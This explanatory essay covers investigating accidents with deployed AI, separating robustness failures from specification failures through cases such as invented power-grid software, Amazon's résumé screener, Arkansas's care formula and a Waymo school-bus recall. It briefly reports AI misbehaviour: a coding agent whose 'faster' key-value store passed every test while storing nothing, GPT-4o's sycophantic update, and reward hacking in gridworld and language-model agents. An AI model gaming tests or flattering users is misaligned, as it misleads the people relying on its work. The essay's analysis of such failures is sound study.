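# Accidents with deployed AI: systems that fail at their task and systems that do harm while meeting their specification

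## What an AI accident is and the two ways it happens

An AI accident is harm from an artificial intelligence system that neither its developer (who built it) nor its deployer (who put it to use) intended, and that no attacker or malicious user caused. Accidents happen in two main ways. A system can fail at its task, as when software meant to find fractures in X-rays misses them. Engineers call this a robustness failure. A system can also do its task and still cause harm, because the people who set the task chose the wrong one or left something out. Engineers call this a specification failure. The two can look alike, since both end in a result that nobody wanted, but they have different causes, and a fix for one may not help with the other.

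### Accidents and deliberate harm

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes an accident as a case where a designer had some task in mind, perhaps only informally, and the system built for it produced harmful and unexpected results. This description doesn't require bad luck or a broken part. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of possible catastrophes, states explicitly that a system can carry out its assigned task effectively and still bring about what its designers were trying to avoid.

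*The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) distinguishes several forms of deliberate harm, drawing on the AI Incident Database, a public collection of more than 1,200 cases of harm or near misses. In harm by design, the developer builds the system to do damage, as with apps that make fake nude pictures of real people. In misuse, only the user means harm, as when members of the forum 4chan used a commercial voice generator to imitate celebrities saying hateful things. In an attack, an outsider tampers with the system or its inputs.

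*Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 AI incidents, has a usable rule for separating accidents from misuse, based on how the system was being used rather than whether it worked. Harm from a system's errors, bias or design is an accident if people were using the system for its evident purpose. Using it for another purpose is misuse, even when the system works perfectly, as the voice generator did.

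Intent is harder to establish than use. Hoffmann treats it as a spectrum from unforeseeable harm to open malice, with a good deal of negligence and reckless disregard in between. Outsiders can rarely see how a company reached its decisions, so she counts a doubtful case as unintentional unless evidence points the other way. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes accidents more narrowly, as cases where developers had good intentions and followed reasonable safety practices. But investigators usually have to find out whether the developer followed reasonable practices, so it makes little sense to require the answer before they start.

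Official definitions of an "AI incident" are even wider. The OECD's, quoted in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025), covers any event in which the "development, use or malfunction" of an AI system leads to harm to people, infrastructure, rights, property or the environment. It includes deliberate harm and accidents, and because it covers use as well as malfunction, it also includes harm from systems that worked. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) points out that definitions differ on whether harm must have occurred. A near miss may therefore count as an incident in one register but not in another.

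### How a trained model gets its task

A machine-learning model gets its task indirectly, from data and a formula, whereas ordinary software gets explicit instructions from a programmer. *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021) illustrates this with the picture puzzles that websites use to keep out bots. The developers collect image tiles (the data) and mark each one as showing a traffic light or not (the label). They then choose an objective function, a formula whose value is higher when the model makes more errors. Training changes the model's parameters, the numbers that make it up, a little at a time to lower this value. If a system learns by acting rather than from labelled examples, a reward replaces the error count, and training increases it.

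Training cannot take into account something the developers want if it is in neither the data nor the formula. The formula is almost always a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what matters. "Misclassify as few of these training pictures as possible" stands in for "classify any picture correctly". For language models, "predict the next word" stands in for "give a sensible response", a proxy that Rudner and Toner judged powerful but far from perfect.

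They distinguish three levels at which one can describe a system's task, using a robot that moves a mug:

- The ideal specification is what the designers want, whether or not anyone has written it down: the mug gets from one place to another within a certain time, and neither the mug nor anything else breaks.
- The design specification is what they actually build in. For the robot it might be a formula that rewards keeping a distance from other objects and penalises slowness or putting the mug in the wrong place.
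- The revealed specification is what the robot does once it is in use.

Each kind of accident corresponds to a gap between two of these levels. In a specification failure, the system meets its design specification but causes harm because that specification differs from the ideal one or leaves something out. For example, the robot may keep its distance, arrive on time and put the mug in the right place, but scald someone on the way because no term in the formula concerned a full mug. In a robustness failure, the system does not meet its design specification under conditions it encounters in use. For example, in an unfamiliar kitchen the robot may fail to detect a glass vase and knock it over, even though the formula included a term for distance.

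Robustness failures often come from distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained or tested on and the data it receives in use, but they can also come from errors in the software. Hoffmann describes an algorithm that set hours of home care for disabled people in Arkansas. It mishandled conditions such as diabetes and cerebral palsy and got the calculation wrong for more than 19% of the people in the programme. The inputs were normal, since these were the people the programme served. The software errors were found only when a lawsuit forced an inspection.

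Rudner and Toner's real example of specification failure is a résumé-screening tool that Amazon developed. The company wanted the tool to rate strong candidates highly, but trained it on the résumés of people it had already hired, which amounted to asking for high ratings for candidates who resembled past hires. The tool learned to mimic the gender disparity in Amazon's earlier hiring and marked down résumés with phrases such as "women's chess club captain". It is unclear how far Amazon used the tool in practice.

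*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) also defines the split mathematically. It uses small grid worlds in which a learning agent receives a reward *R*, while the experimenters keep a hidden score *R*\* that measures what they want. A poor result is a robustness problem if *R* = *R*\* and a specification problem if *R* ≠ *R*\*. In one world, the agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal and loses one for every step, and a box stands in its way. The shorter route pushes the box into a place it can't be moved back from, while the longer route leaves it movable. *R* doesn't depend on where the box ends up, so an agent that maximises *R* takes the shorter route. *R*\* deducts 5 points if the box ends up against a wall and 10 if it ends up in a corner. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) applies the same worlds and the same split to agents that run on language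 models.

An investigator can print out and compare both functions in a gridworld, but has to reconstruct *R*\* in a hospital or a bank. Leike and colleagues explain that it exists there only implicitly, in the behaviour the designer wishes for.

### Two blackouts

*AI Accidents*, a policy brief (Arnold and Toner, 2021), illustrates the contrast with two invented accidents. In one, a large utility called Enercorp lets software named OptiVolt decide which of its power stations run. OptiVolt uses a model trained on years of energy-market data to predict prices and profits minute by minute. It starts plants up when expected profit is high and shuts them down when expected profit falls below zero. One day, during routine debugging, an engineer at the regional grid operator accidentally lets simulated data showing a massive oversupply of electricity into a public feed that OptiVolt reads. The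 error lasts only a few seconds, but by then OptiVolt has shut down several major plants, causing a blackout across the region.

A year later Enercorp is running a new version that detects and discards obviously false inputs. A heat wave arrives and electricity prices soar. The software rapidly ramps plants up and down to exploit local price differences, which earns the company huge profits, but its algorithm doesn't account for wear on the equipment. In the fifth week dozens of turbines fail, the grid becomes unstable and the power goes out again.

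The first blackout is a robustness failure. Enercorp wanted profitable generation and built the software to deliver it, but false data led the software to shut down plants it should have kept running. The second is a specification failure. The prices and profits were real, and the software did what Enercorp had built it to do, but Enercorp presumably also wanted the turbines to still work in the autumn. The new input filter was a sensible repair for the first accident but irrelevant to the second, because the software received no false data during the heat wave.

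OptiVolt's first blackout was a robustness failure even though the software followed its instructions to shut plants down when the forecast went negative. Every program follows its own code, so if that were enough to meet a design specification, no software could ever have a robustness failure. A useful specification has to describe the task in terms of the world (run the plants when running them pays), not just the numbers that reach the machine. An investigator's wording of the specification can therefore decide how the accident is classified, which is a good reason to base the wording on documents that predate the accident.

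If a saboteur had fed in the simulated data on purpose, the first blackout would have been an attack rather than an accident, even though the weakness in OptiVolt would have been the same. Arnold and Toner classify by weakness, so they put such attacks under robustness. In one of their scenarios, insurgents paint patterns on school buses so that a military targeting system mistakes the buses for enemy vehicles.

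### How the classification developed

In 2016, Amodei and colleagues sorted accidents into three groups by where the process went wrong. In the first, the designer may have written down the wrong objective. In the second, the designer may know the right objective but find it impractical to check often. For example, a cleaning robot should ask before throwing away a stray phone, but it can't ask about every object it finds. In the third, the objective may be right but the training data or the learning is poor, so that habits a robot picked up in an office become dangerous on a factory floor. "AI Safety Gridworlds" (2017) reduced the three groups to two and no longer had a separate group for objectives that are impractical to check often.

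In 2018 DeepMind's safety researchers grouped AI safety problems under specification, robustness and assurance. Alexander (2018), in *AI and safety*, a message to a mailing list of safety engineers, credited their blog with the terms "ideal" and "revealed" specification, and noted that the two can also differ outside machine learning and even outside software. CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, uses the same three headings in its overview of AI safety, which explicitly leaves out how organisations fit systems into existing networks and train operators. Arnold and Toner, also writing for CSET, define an assurance failure as one where people cannot adequately monitor or control the system while it runs. Such a failure explains why nobody stopped the harm, rather than what caused it, and can accompany a failure of specification or robustness.

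Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) divides risks differently, by the remedy each needs. It focuses on severe harm from very capable future systems. Besides misuse and slow-moving "structural" risks, its categories are "misalignment", where the AI system knowingly causes harm, and "mistakes", where it causes harm without knowing it. "Knowing" is defined very broadly to include anything in the model or its training process from which one could in principle predict the harmful output, so a flawed reward or a learned statistical bias counts as misalignment. An agent that burns out a power line because it was unaware that the line needed maintenance has made a mistake.

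This classification does not exactly match the older pair. The second OptiVolt blackout looks like misalignment, since the objective was faulty. But if the software received no data on the state of the turbines, the blackout looks just as much like the case of the burnt-out power line. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that their areas overlap and leave gaps. The older question is easier to answer in accident work, because there are generally records of what a company built a system to do, while determining what a model "knew" is a research problem.

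Hoffmann's scheme, based on recorded cases, has three unintentional mechanisms. "AI failures", the most common in her sample, are errors, malfunctions, declining performance and biased output. Failures of human oversight are cases where the person supervising the system should have caught the problem and did not. Integration harm comes from placing a working AI system in a setting where its normal operation has bad side effects. For example, Starbucks used scheduling software that matched staff to expected customers and saved money, but left employees with erratic incomes and erratic hours set at short notice. Chicago's police installed a gunfire detector that sent officers out about 70 times a day, and responses to emergency calls slowed. The Starbucks case is also a specification failure, since the objective left out the workers' need for stable hours. The Chicago case is harder to attribute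 to the objective, because a detector can identify gunshots correctly and still occupy officers who are needed elsewhere.

The schemes differ most on bias. Arnold and Toner describe a hypothetical skin-cancer app, trained and tested mainly on people in northern Europe, that misses cancers on dark skin, and they classify this as a robustness failure. Rudner and Toner call Amazon's tool misspecified. Shah and colleagues put a loan system that disproportionately rejects minority applicants under misalignment, and Hoffmann counts all biased output as AI failure. Much of the disagreement goes away if "bias" is treated as the name of a result that either mechanism can produce. The app's developers specified the right task, finding cancer, but had too little data on some of the people who would use it, while Amazon's developers specified the wrong task. An accident report that gives only "bias"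 as the cause therefore doesn't identify what went wrong.

Goal misgeneralisation, which DeepMind (2022) described, is harder to classify as one or the other. A system trained on a correct specification learns a different goal that happened to fit the training situations, then pursues that goal competently in new ones. By the definitions above this is a robustness failure, because the system departs from its design specification. But it looks like a specification failure, because nothing seems to malfunction and the behaviour is just as skilled and purposeful.

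### Why the repair depends on the kind

Amodei and colleagues write that when the objective is wrong, harm follows "even in the limit of perfect learning and infinite data". More data and better training, the natural fixes for a robustness failure, can then make the harm worse. A more accurate price forecast would have driven Enercorp's turbines harder. A résumé tool that learned Amazon's past decisions more accurately would have reproduced the disparity more closely. Social media companies train recommendation systems to keep users engaged, and some users find extremist material highly engaging, so a system that predicts engagement better will identify those users more reliably.

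The opposite error is to change the task when the problem was that the system performed it badly. If Enercorp had responded to the first blackout by heavily penalizing the software for shutting plants down, the software would have kept them running through a real oversupply, and false data could still have caused other errors. Similarly, rewording the instruction "find cancer" won't help an app that was trained on too few pictures of dark skin.

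A recent software case had both faults. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) discusses an AI coding agent assigned to speed up a key-value store, a simple database that saves a value under a name and returns it on request. The agent's version was six times faster and passed every correctness test, but it had stopped storing anything. The values in the test followed a predictable pattern, so the program regenerated them on demand. Nobody had written down that a store must keep what its clients give it, an omission Krentsel and colleagues call a requirement gap. The test conditions also differed from real use, where values are arbitrary, a mismatch they call a model gap. Fixing either gap would have left the other in place. Even a mathematical proof of correctness would have shown only that the program met the stated requirements under the assumed conditions.

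### The order of an investigation

An investigation should therefore begin with documents and people, and turn to the model afterwards. Once it is reasonably clear that nobody caused the harm on purpose, the investigator establishes what those responsible wanted the system to do and what they built or trained it to do. Until both are written down, nobody can say whether a given output was an error. The investigator then tests performance, by checking whether the system met its design specification under the conditions of the accident, and then the task, by checking whether the harm would have happened even if the system had performed perfectly. The second test is worth running even when the first finds a fault, because a system can have faults in both performance and task, as the key-value store did, and investigators tend to stop at the first explanation that fits. *How Could AI Eliminate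 Humanity?* warns against the opposite habit of automatically blaming the objective, and calls for tracing each failure to specification, learning, execution or some interaction among them.

The search then widens to operators, procedures and the workplace, since many safety engineers think accidents arise from whole systems rather than single parts. Each fault then gets its own remedy, followed by the report and the question of who is responsible. This order will not hold in an emergency, when a deployer may have to switch a system off before anyone knows why it did harm. In that case the first job is to preserve the model version, its inputs and its logs, because retraining or an update can destroy the only evidence of what the system was doing at the time.

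## Establishing what the system was meant to do

An investigation starts by recovering the ideal, design and revealed specifications, and the evidence for them is rarely in one place. The developer may have the requirements and the training data, while the deployer has the contract and may have changed a setting after delivery. People will also have wanted things that they never wrote down.

### What to collect

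| What to collect | Level | What it settles |
|---|---|---|
| Stated purpose: proposals, advertising, instructions to users, interviews with the people who commissioned the system | Ideal | What they wanted, and what they led others to expect |
| Contract and written requirements | Design | What the developer agreed to build, and whether anyone asked for the thing that was missing |
| Training label, objective or reward | Design | What the model learned to predict or maximise, whatever the product's name suggests |
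| Thresholds | Design | The score at which the system acts, and so how many misses someone accepted in return for fewer false alarms |
| Intended users and conditions of use | Design | Whether the accident happened within the range the developer planned for |
| Acceptance tests | Design | What the developer or buyer checked before release, and what result they considered good enough |
| Logs, inputs and the model version in use | Revealed | What the system did |

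Every item needs a date and an author, because people may describe a system's purpose differently once it has hurt someone. It also helps to compare the items, because a mismatch between the stated purpose and the training label, as in Amazon's résumé tool, is a sign of a specification failure that an investigator can spot before running any tests.

The car industry has more exact terms for some of these items. *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (ISO 21448, 2022), a standard from the International Organization for Standardization, covers cars that rely on complex sensors and algorithms to understand their surroundings. It uses "operational design domain" for the specific conditions under which a driving system should work, including the car's own speed. It also defines an "acceptance criterion" as the tolerable risk, for example one accident per so many kilometres, a figure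 a company might derive from traffic statistics. A "validation target" is the result the company will accept as evidence that the criterion is met, for example a certain number of hours without hazardous behaviour. A car can reach the target and still fail to meet the criterion if it was tested for too few hours or on roads that were too easy.

Two of ISO's notes are useful for many systems besides cars. Many organisations keep safety requirements in databases that they don't call "the specification", so an investigator who asks only for the specification may never see them. A driver may also expect different behaviour from what the developer intended, so advertising and user instructions belong in the investigator's file.

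### Why the record has gaps

Machine learning is most useful for tasks whose rules nobody can write down. No dermatologist could list the pixel patterns that make a photograph of a mole worrying, so developers train the system on labelled photographs instead. But those photographs don't show what the system should do in cases unlike any of them. Arnold and Toner attribute specification problems to this lack of a simple rule that captures everything people want.

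Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, define a failure as a departure from "explicitly specified or implicitly expected behavior". For a learned system, many of the important expectations are implicit, and the investigator has to reconstruct them.

A company may instead offer a test score, such as "94% accurate". But that score is an average over one set of cases, generally a random sample from the same source as the training data. It doesn't show whom the errors affect, or how the system performs on kinds of cases missing from the sample. Two models with the same score can also behave differently in use. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) studied this problem in detail in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*.

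Training searches for a predictor *f* with a low average penalty, E[ℓ(*f*(*X*), *Y*)], where *X* is an input, *Y* is its correct label and ℓ is the penalty for a wrong prediction. The average is over the population that the training data came from. Training is underspecified if it could return many predictors with about equally low average penalties. Those predictors may still make different predictions for cases from other populations.

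One of their examples is a simple model of an epidemic, with a transmission rate β and an average infectious period *D*. Infections initially grow at the rate β − 1/*D*, so only that difference can be estimated from early data. A disease with β = 0.3 per day and *D* = 10 days and one with β = 0.7 and *D* = 2 both start out growing at 0.2 per day. At its peak, however, the first infects about 30% of the population at once, and the second less than 5%. Both fit the early data perfectly, so those data can't be used to choose between the two forecasts.

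D'Amour and colleagues then looked for the same effect in image classifiers. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard model, on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The copies differed only in their random seed, an arbitrary number that fixes the chance elements of training. On the ordinary test the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the test pictures they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's score on the ordinary test was a poor predictor of its score on the pixelated one. A larger model trained on far more data did better on average, but its copies' scores also diverged on some kinds of damaged picture.

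The drop in the average is an ordinary effect of distribution shift. The wider spread is due to underspecification. The developers' choice of seed made no visible difference to the test score but affected how well the model handled bad pictures.

Other faults appear in every copy. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin-lesion classifier that relied on the ink marks surgeons draw around suspicious spots. The ink predicted cancer in the training data, so any copy that learned those data well would use it. If the training data and code survive, an investigator can retrain the model with several new seeds and check which copies have the fault. A fault in every copy points to the data or the label, while a fault in only some copies means that the developers' data and tests did not determine that behaviour.

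The evidence from medicine is more mixed. Ten copies of a classifier for diabetic eye disease varied significantly more in accuracy on images from a camera type absent from the training data than on the standard test. Ten copies of a skin-condition classifier also varied in accuracy within skin types, but sampling noise could explain the variation for three of the four types analysed. The fourth had a p-value of 0.03, which is weak evidence for one of four tests, and D'Amour and colleagues call the result exploratory.

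### How car standards divide the causes

Car engineers have two standards for unintended hazards. The older, ISO 26262, deals with malfunctions. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 1* (2018) covers random hardware failures, such as a dead chip, and systematic failures, such as a mistake in the code. FAME's *Malfunctioning behaviour* (2025), an entry in a taxonomy of automated driving, defines the term as failure or unintended behaviour "with respect to its design intent". ISO 26262 assumes that the design intent is safe.

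That assumption is a poor fit for a car that steers by camera. The camera, the chip and the code can all be free of faults while the car still fails to recognise a pedestrian in low sun. ISO 21448 covers such hazards and leaves the faults to ISO 26262. ISO divides their causes into two kinds:

- An insufficiency of specification is a specification, possibly incomplete, that contributes to hazardous behaviour when some triggering condition occurs. For example, if the specification for a cruise control is incomplete about following distance, the car may drive too close to the one in front.
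- A performance insufficiency is a limit on what the technology can do, such as a sensor's range. For example, an emergency braking system may mistake a road sign for a vehicle and brake hard on a motorway.

An insufficiency of specification corresponds closely to a specification failure. A robustness failure may be either a performance insufficiency or a malfunction, and the two need different fixes. A garage can replace a broken sensor, but a sensor that works as designed and has too short a range needs a new design.

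ISO concedes that one could classify all these insufficiencies as systematic faults, which would put them under the older standard. It keeps them separate because they call for different safety measures. ISO's own two categories can also be hard to tell apart. If a system can't handle an uncommon road sign because the specification omitted it, ISO treats this as an insufficiency of specification. A machine-learning engineer who found the same sign missing from the training data might well call it distribution shift. The correct classification would depend on whether the written requirement was "recognise these 200 signs" or "recognise road signs".

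ISO 21448 also covers foreseeable misuse, which it defines as using a system in a way the manufacturer didn't intend, but without meaning to cause harm. Examples include switching on a motorway function in a town, or falling asleep while a system that needs supervision is driving. Any resulting harm would still be an accident in the sense used here, and the investigator should check the instructions in the manual and the warnings in the car.

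As of December 2026, the editions in force are the first edition of ISO 21448, from June 2022, and the second edition of ISO 26262, from December 2018. Both are under revision. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2026) was a working draft in July, and ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 8* (2026) and *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 10* (2026) went to ballot as drafts on 14 October. An investigator needs the edition that applied when the manufacturer developed the car. The 2018 edition of ISO 26262, for instance, exempts systems already on the market or in development when it came out.

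### Written specifications for language models

A general-purpose language model has no single task, so some developers publish long documents on how their models should behave. *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's document, the Model Spec, as containing firm limits, defaults, guidance for grey areas and worked examples. Each section has one of five levels of authority (root, system, developer, user or guideline), and when principles conflict, the one with the higher level takes precedence.

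According to *Living constitutions* (2026), the 2023 version of Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models consisted of short, precise rules for choosing between responses and drew on sources as different as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service. The current version favours broad values and good judgement over rigid rules. This approach may guide a model better in situations nobody foresaw, but it gives an investigator fewer precise statements to check a particular reply against.

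The design specification includes both these documents and the rewards used in training, and the two can diverge. In April 2025, for example, an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o flatter its users, although the Model Spec prohibited sycophancy. Xie and colleagues point out that outsiders don't know which version of the Spec OpenAI used to train a given model. An investigator should therefore ask the developer which version and rewards it used, rather than rely on the version on its website.

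Some studies take the documents as given and measure whether models follow them. *SpecEval* (2025) tested how well 16 models from six developers followed published specifications. A poor score could result from a flaw in the model or in the document, since a model can't fully follow rules that conflict.

In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for faults in model specifications. They had language models write more than 300,000 requests that put two values in conflict. In one, a user who is about to face the board wants a paragraph promising, without caveats, that moving to the cloud will halve the company's IT costs. Twelve models answered the requests, and another model rated each answer from 0 to 6 on how far it favoured each value. The researchers measured disagreement by the standard deviation of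 the ratings across models.

Three judge models then checked replies from five OpenAI models against the Model Spec. Where the five models disagreed most, a majority of the judges found that all five replies broke the Spec in 9.7% of cases, compared with 0.7% where the models disagreed least. Zhang and colleagues reason that if five quite different replies all break the rules, the rules are probably flawed. They found conflicts between the principle "assume best intentions" and safety restrictions, as well as gaps in the Spec. For example, when a user asked how to build a weapon for self-defence, some models only refused, while others also suggested safer ways to protect oneself. The Spec gave the judges no basis for preferring the more helpful reply.

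The judges often disagreed, with a Fleiss' kappa of only 0.42 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). One parent wanted a home-school science course without evolution or climate change. OpenAI's o3 rated a reply that supplied one as compliant because it contained no falsehoods, while Claude 4 Sonnet rated the omission as a breach of factual accuracy. If an objection from any one judge counts, the 9.7% rises to 49.4%. An investigator who uses a language model to decide whether a reply broke the rules should try more than one model and also read the rule.

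Xie and colleagues consider disagreement between models an unreliable sign of a faulty document. Models may disagree because their training or ability differs, and they may all resolve a contradiction the same way, which would hide it. The researchers instead examined the text of the Spec, breaking it into 405 rules, each with a condition for when it applies and the behaviour it requires. They grouped related rules of equal authority and had a language model search each group for a concrete situation in which two rules applied and no reply could satisfy both. The model had to account for the Spec's exceptions and examples. The search produced 13 candidates, and five survived a manual check. OpenAI's Spec team responded positively to these five and began internal discussions.

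In one of the five cases, a user submits code containing a syntax error and asks the model to add explanatory comments and reply only with code. One rule requires the model to change nothing the user didn't ask it to change, while another requires code intended for use to run. Adding only the comments breaks the second rule, and fixing the error breaks the first. Both rules have user-level authority, so ranking them by authority doesn't resolve the conflict. An investigator who considered only the broken rule would record a robustness failure, although even a perfect model would have broken one of the two.

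Some conflicts come from wording rather than substance. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes two remedies borrowed from American law. One is to give models principles of interpretation like those that constrain judges, and the other is to rewrite ambiguous rules until models apply them more consistently. The paper's first results were promising.

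System cards, the safety reports that developers publish with new models, are another source of written claims. *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* (Moshood, Bolante and colleagues, 2026) found 56 safety claims in three areas of the cards for Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Prompting the model could test only 29 of them, since many of the others concerned internal workings or evaluations that outsiders can't repeat. SORRY-Bench, a common set of unsafe requests, covered 17 of the 29. A good result on that benchmark is therefore no evidence for the other 39 claims, even those on the same general topic.

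### Whether the verdict depends on the choice of specification

This evidence may yield several specifications for the same system. An obvious objection is that if the verdict depends on the specification, an investigator can reach either verdict by choosing which document to use.

Arnold and Toner imagine a skin-cancer app whose data is mainly northern European. The app is highly accurate in the developer's field tests, and millions of Americans use it to decide whether to see a doctor. A few years later, researchers notice thousands of additional late-stage diagnoses and hundreds of deaths among Black patients.

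Suppose the acceptance test required the app to detect 90% of cancers, and 980 of the 1,000 cancers in the test set were on light skin and 20 on dark skin. If the app found 95% of the cancers on light skin and only half of those on dark skin, it detected 941 cancers, or 94.1%, and passed. It would have passed with 93.1% even if it had missed all 20 on dark skin. This was a specification failure if the app was meant to be "accurate on the test set", because it met a specification that didn't require accuracy on dark skin. It was a robustness failure if the app was meant to be "accurate for its users", because it failed at its task for some of them.

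In a dispute, a developer may prefer to judge the app by the acceptance test, because the app passed it, while patients will point to the advertising. Implicit expectations don't settle the argument either. Nobody expected a cancer app to miss cancers, or a power company's software to wreck its turbines, and if every disappointed expectation counted as failing at the task, there would be no specification failures.

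A verdict can be relative to a specification and still be checkable, as long as the investigator records which specification it uses. If a report says only that "the app was inaccurate", readers can argue about what "inaccurate" means. It is much more useful to write that the app met the acceptance test of a given date but not the purpose stated to users, because it missed half the cancers on dark skin. Someone who disagrees can then dispute the date, the reading of the document or the measurement. Both verdicts can be true, and each identifies something to repair. The model needs to be trained on more pictures of dark skin, and the acceptance test needs to include enough of them to show whether the retrained model works.

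If a report needs one main verdict, there is a good case for basing it on the task as the developer described it to buyers and users before the accident. Passing an acceptance test is evidence that a system can do its task, but if the test defined the task, any system that passed would be correct by definition. Judged against the developer's description, the app's main fault is a robustness failure, as Arnold and Toner also classify it. The choice is harder when the early documents don't describe the task or contradict one another. The investigator then has to infer what people expected from interviews, comparable products or professional norms, and should record that expectation as a reconstruction.

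## Testing whether the system failed at its task

Once the specifications are written down, the investigator can check whether the system met them. It makes sense to look first for a plain mistake in the code or the records, because one may take only a day to find, and any measurement of the model's accuracy will be hard to interpret until it is fixed.

### Faults in the code and the data

Arkansas once relied on nurses to assess how many hours of home care a disabled person needed. Bradley Ledgerwood has cerebral palsy and needs help with eating and dressing, and one such assessment gave him 56 hours a week, according to *Challenging the Use of Algorithm-driven Decision-making in Benefits Determinations* (2020). In 2016 the state switched to a formula that turned a survey of each person's abilities and health problems into a number of hours. Federal officials had approved the state's new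 care programme on the understanding that it would use an objective tool, according to the Arkansas Department of Human Services' *Court Ordered Information*.

By Hoffmann's figure, this formula got the hours wrong for more than 19% of beneficiaries. The Markup (2020) reported that the vendor's errors over diabetes and cerebral palsy lowered the hours of hundreds of people. An investigator can easily find errors this common by picking 20 people at random, working out by hand what the written rules give them, and comparing the answers with the program's. If 19% of results are wrong, a sample of 20 will include at least one wrong result about 98.5% of the time. If only 1% are wrong, the chance falls to 18%, so the sample should also include people with each condition the rules mention.

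Correcting the code would not have ended the dispute. *Medicaid Home-Based Care*, an account by Kevin De Liban, the lawyer who sued the state, reports that about 4,000 of the 8,000 people on the programme faced cuts. If the 19% applies to the same 8,000 people, it amounts to roughly 1,500, so most of the cuts would have come from the formula working as written. Whether the formula was reasonable is a separate question. De Liban found that the state had not projected how large the cuts would be, according to Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (2026).

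Bad records can do the same damage as bad code. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar et al., 2022) describes a formula that Idaho built in 2011 to limit disability benefits. The state's team had to throw out two-thirds of its historical records because of data-entry errors and nonsensical entries, then built the formula on the rest. Idaho called the formula a trade secret until a court ordered its disclosure. In another case from the paper, tenant-screening software attached a false arrest record to Davone Jackson, who lost his chance of low-income housing and spent nearly a year in a motel room with his daughter. In a case like his, the investigator should check the person's record against its original source before examining the software.

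Raji and colleagues classify the Idaho formula as an implementation failure and reserve "robustness" for systems that perform badly when conditions change. Both are robustness failures by the definitions used here, but recording which one occurred is still useful because more training data won't fix a coding error.

### Replaying the failed inputs

If the code and records look sound, the investigator feeds the recorded inputs from the accident into the same version of the system. If the wrong output comes back, the fault is reproducible and the investigator can start to isolate it. If the output is now correct, something differs between the replay and the accident, such as the software version, a setting or the way another program prepared the inputs. Some systems also vary by chance, and a language model may answer the same question differently from one run to the next. The logs may also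 show that the output was correct and that a person or another program changed it afterwards.

When a fault is reproducible, an investigator can change one thing at a time. In Arkansas, according to the AI Incident Database, small changes to a person's answers produced very different hours of home care. Rerunning one person's survey with a single answer changed would have exposed this.

Replay is harder for a car, because a different decision changes what the car sees afterwards. Recorded data are reliable only until the new decision differs from the old one. After that, the investigator needs a simulator.

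Comparing software versions matters in the school-bus recall at Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company. In September 2025 a driverless Waymo in Atlanta stopped for a school bus, then drove around the front of it and past its extended stop arm while children were getting off. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, opened an investigation the next month (NHTSA, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). Because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, the agency thought similar incidents had very likely occurred.

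Waymo gave its explanation in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software had a feature to keep its cars out of the way of priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. The feature had caused no such trouble until a release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. After that, the software sometimes calculated that a car stopped for a school bus was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on to clear the way. Waymo identified the problem in October and updated the whole fleet between 5 and 17 November. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles. Waymo knew of 12 related citations and no collisions.

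The timing supports this explanation but doesn't prove it. The release reached most of the fleet in mid-September, soon after the start of the school year, when the cars were also meeting far more school buses than in July. Either change could explain a rise in violations. Replaying the same encounters through the old and new releases would separate the two causes, as would counting violations per encounter. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), a good model for other investigations, asks Waymo for the evidence that both tests need: how often each car had met a stopped school bus, and the exact software version in every incident. It also asks for video from 30 seconds before each violation to 30 seconds after, matched with renderings of the car's planned path and its predictions for other road users.

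If the task was to obey the law around school buses, this was a robustness failure. Waymo attributes it to a change in the software rather than any change on the roads. In response, Waymo changed the software so that it no longer put clearing the way above staying stopped. If the written requirements had never ranked the two, the specification also had a gap.

The violations also continued. In a letter on file with NHTSA, the school district in Austin, Texas, counted 19 illegal passes, five of them after Waymo's letter of 5 November said that updates were in place. Some of those five could have involved cars still waiting for the update, so the version number matters. That explanation no longer works for January, when the district's count had reached 24, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported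 that Waymo had collected data on the district's buses in December, apparently to help its cars recognise the buses' signals. If the cars were misreading the lights, changing how they ranked priorities would not have helped.

In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles, into whether the fix was adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents under review happened after the fix. Waymo replied that it had received no school-bus citation since March, according to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* (2026). That is encouraging, but a citation requires someone to see and report the violation, and schools close for the summer. The rate of violations per school-bus encounter would be better evidence.

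### Performance where the system is used

Replay explains individual errors. To find out whether they belong to a pattern, the investigator has to test the system on many cases from the place where it is used, ideally with someone other than the developer running the test. Researchers call this external validation.

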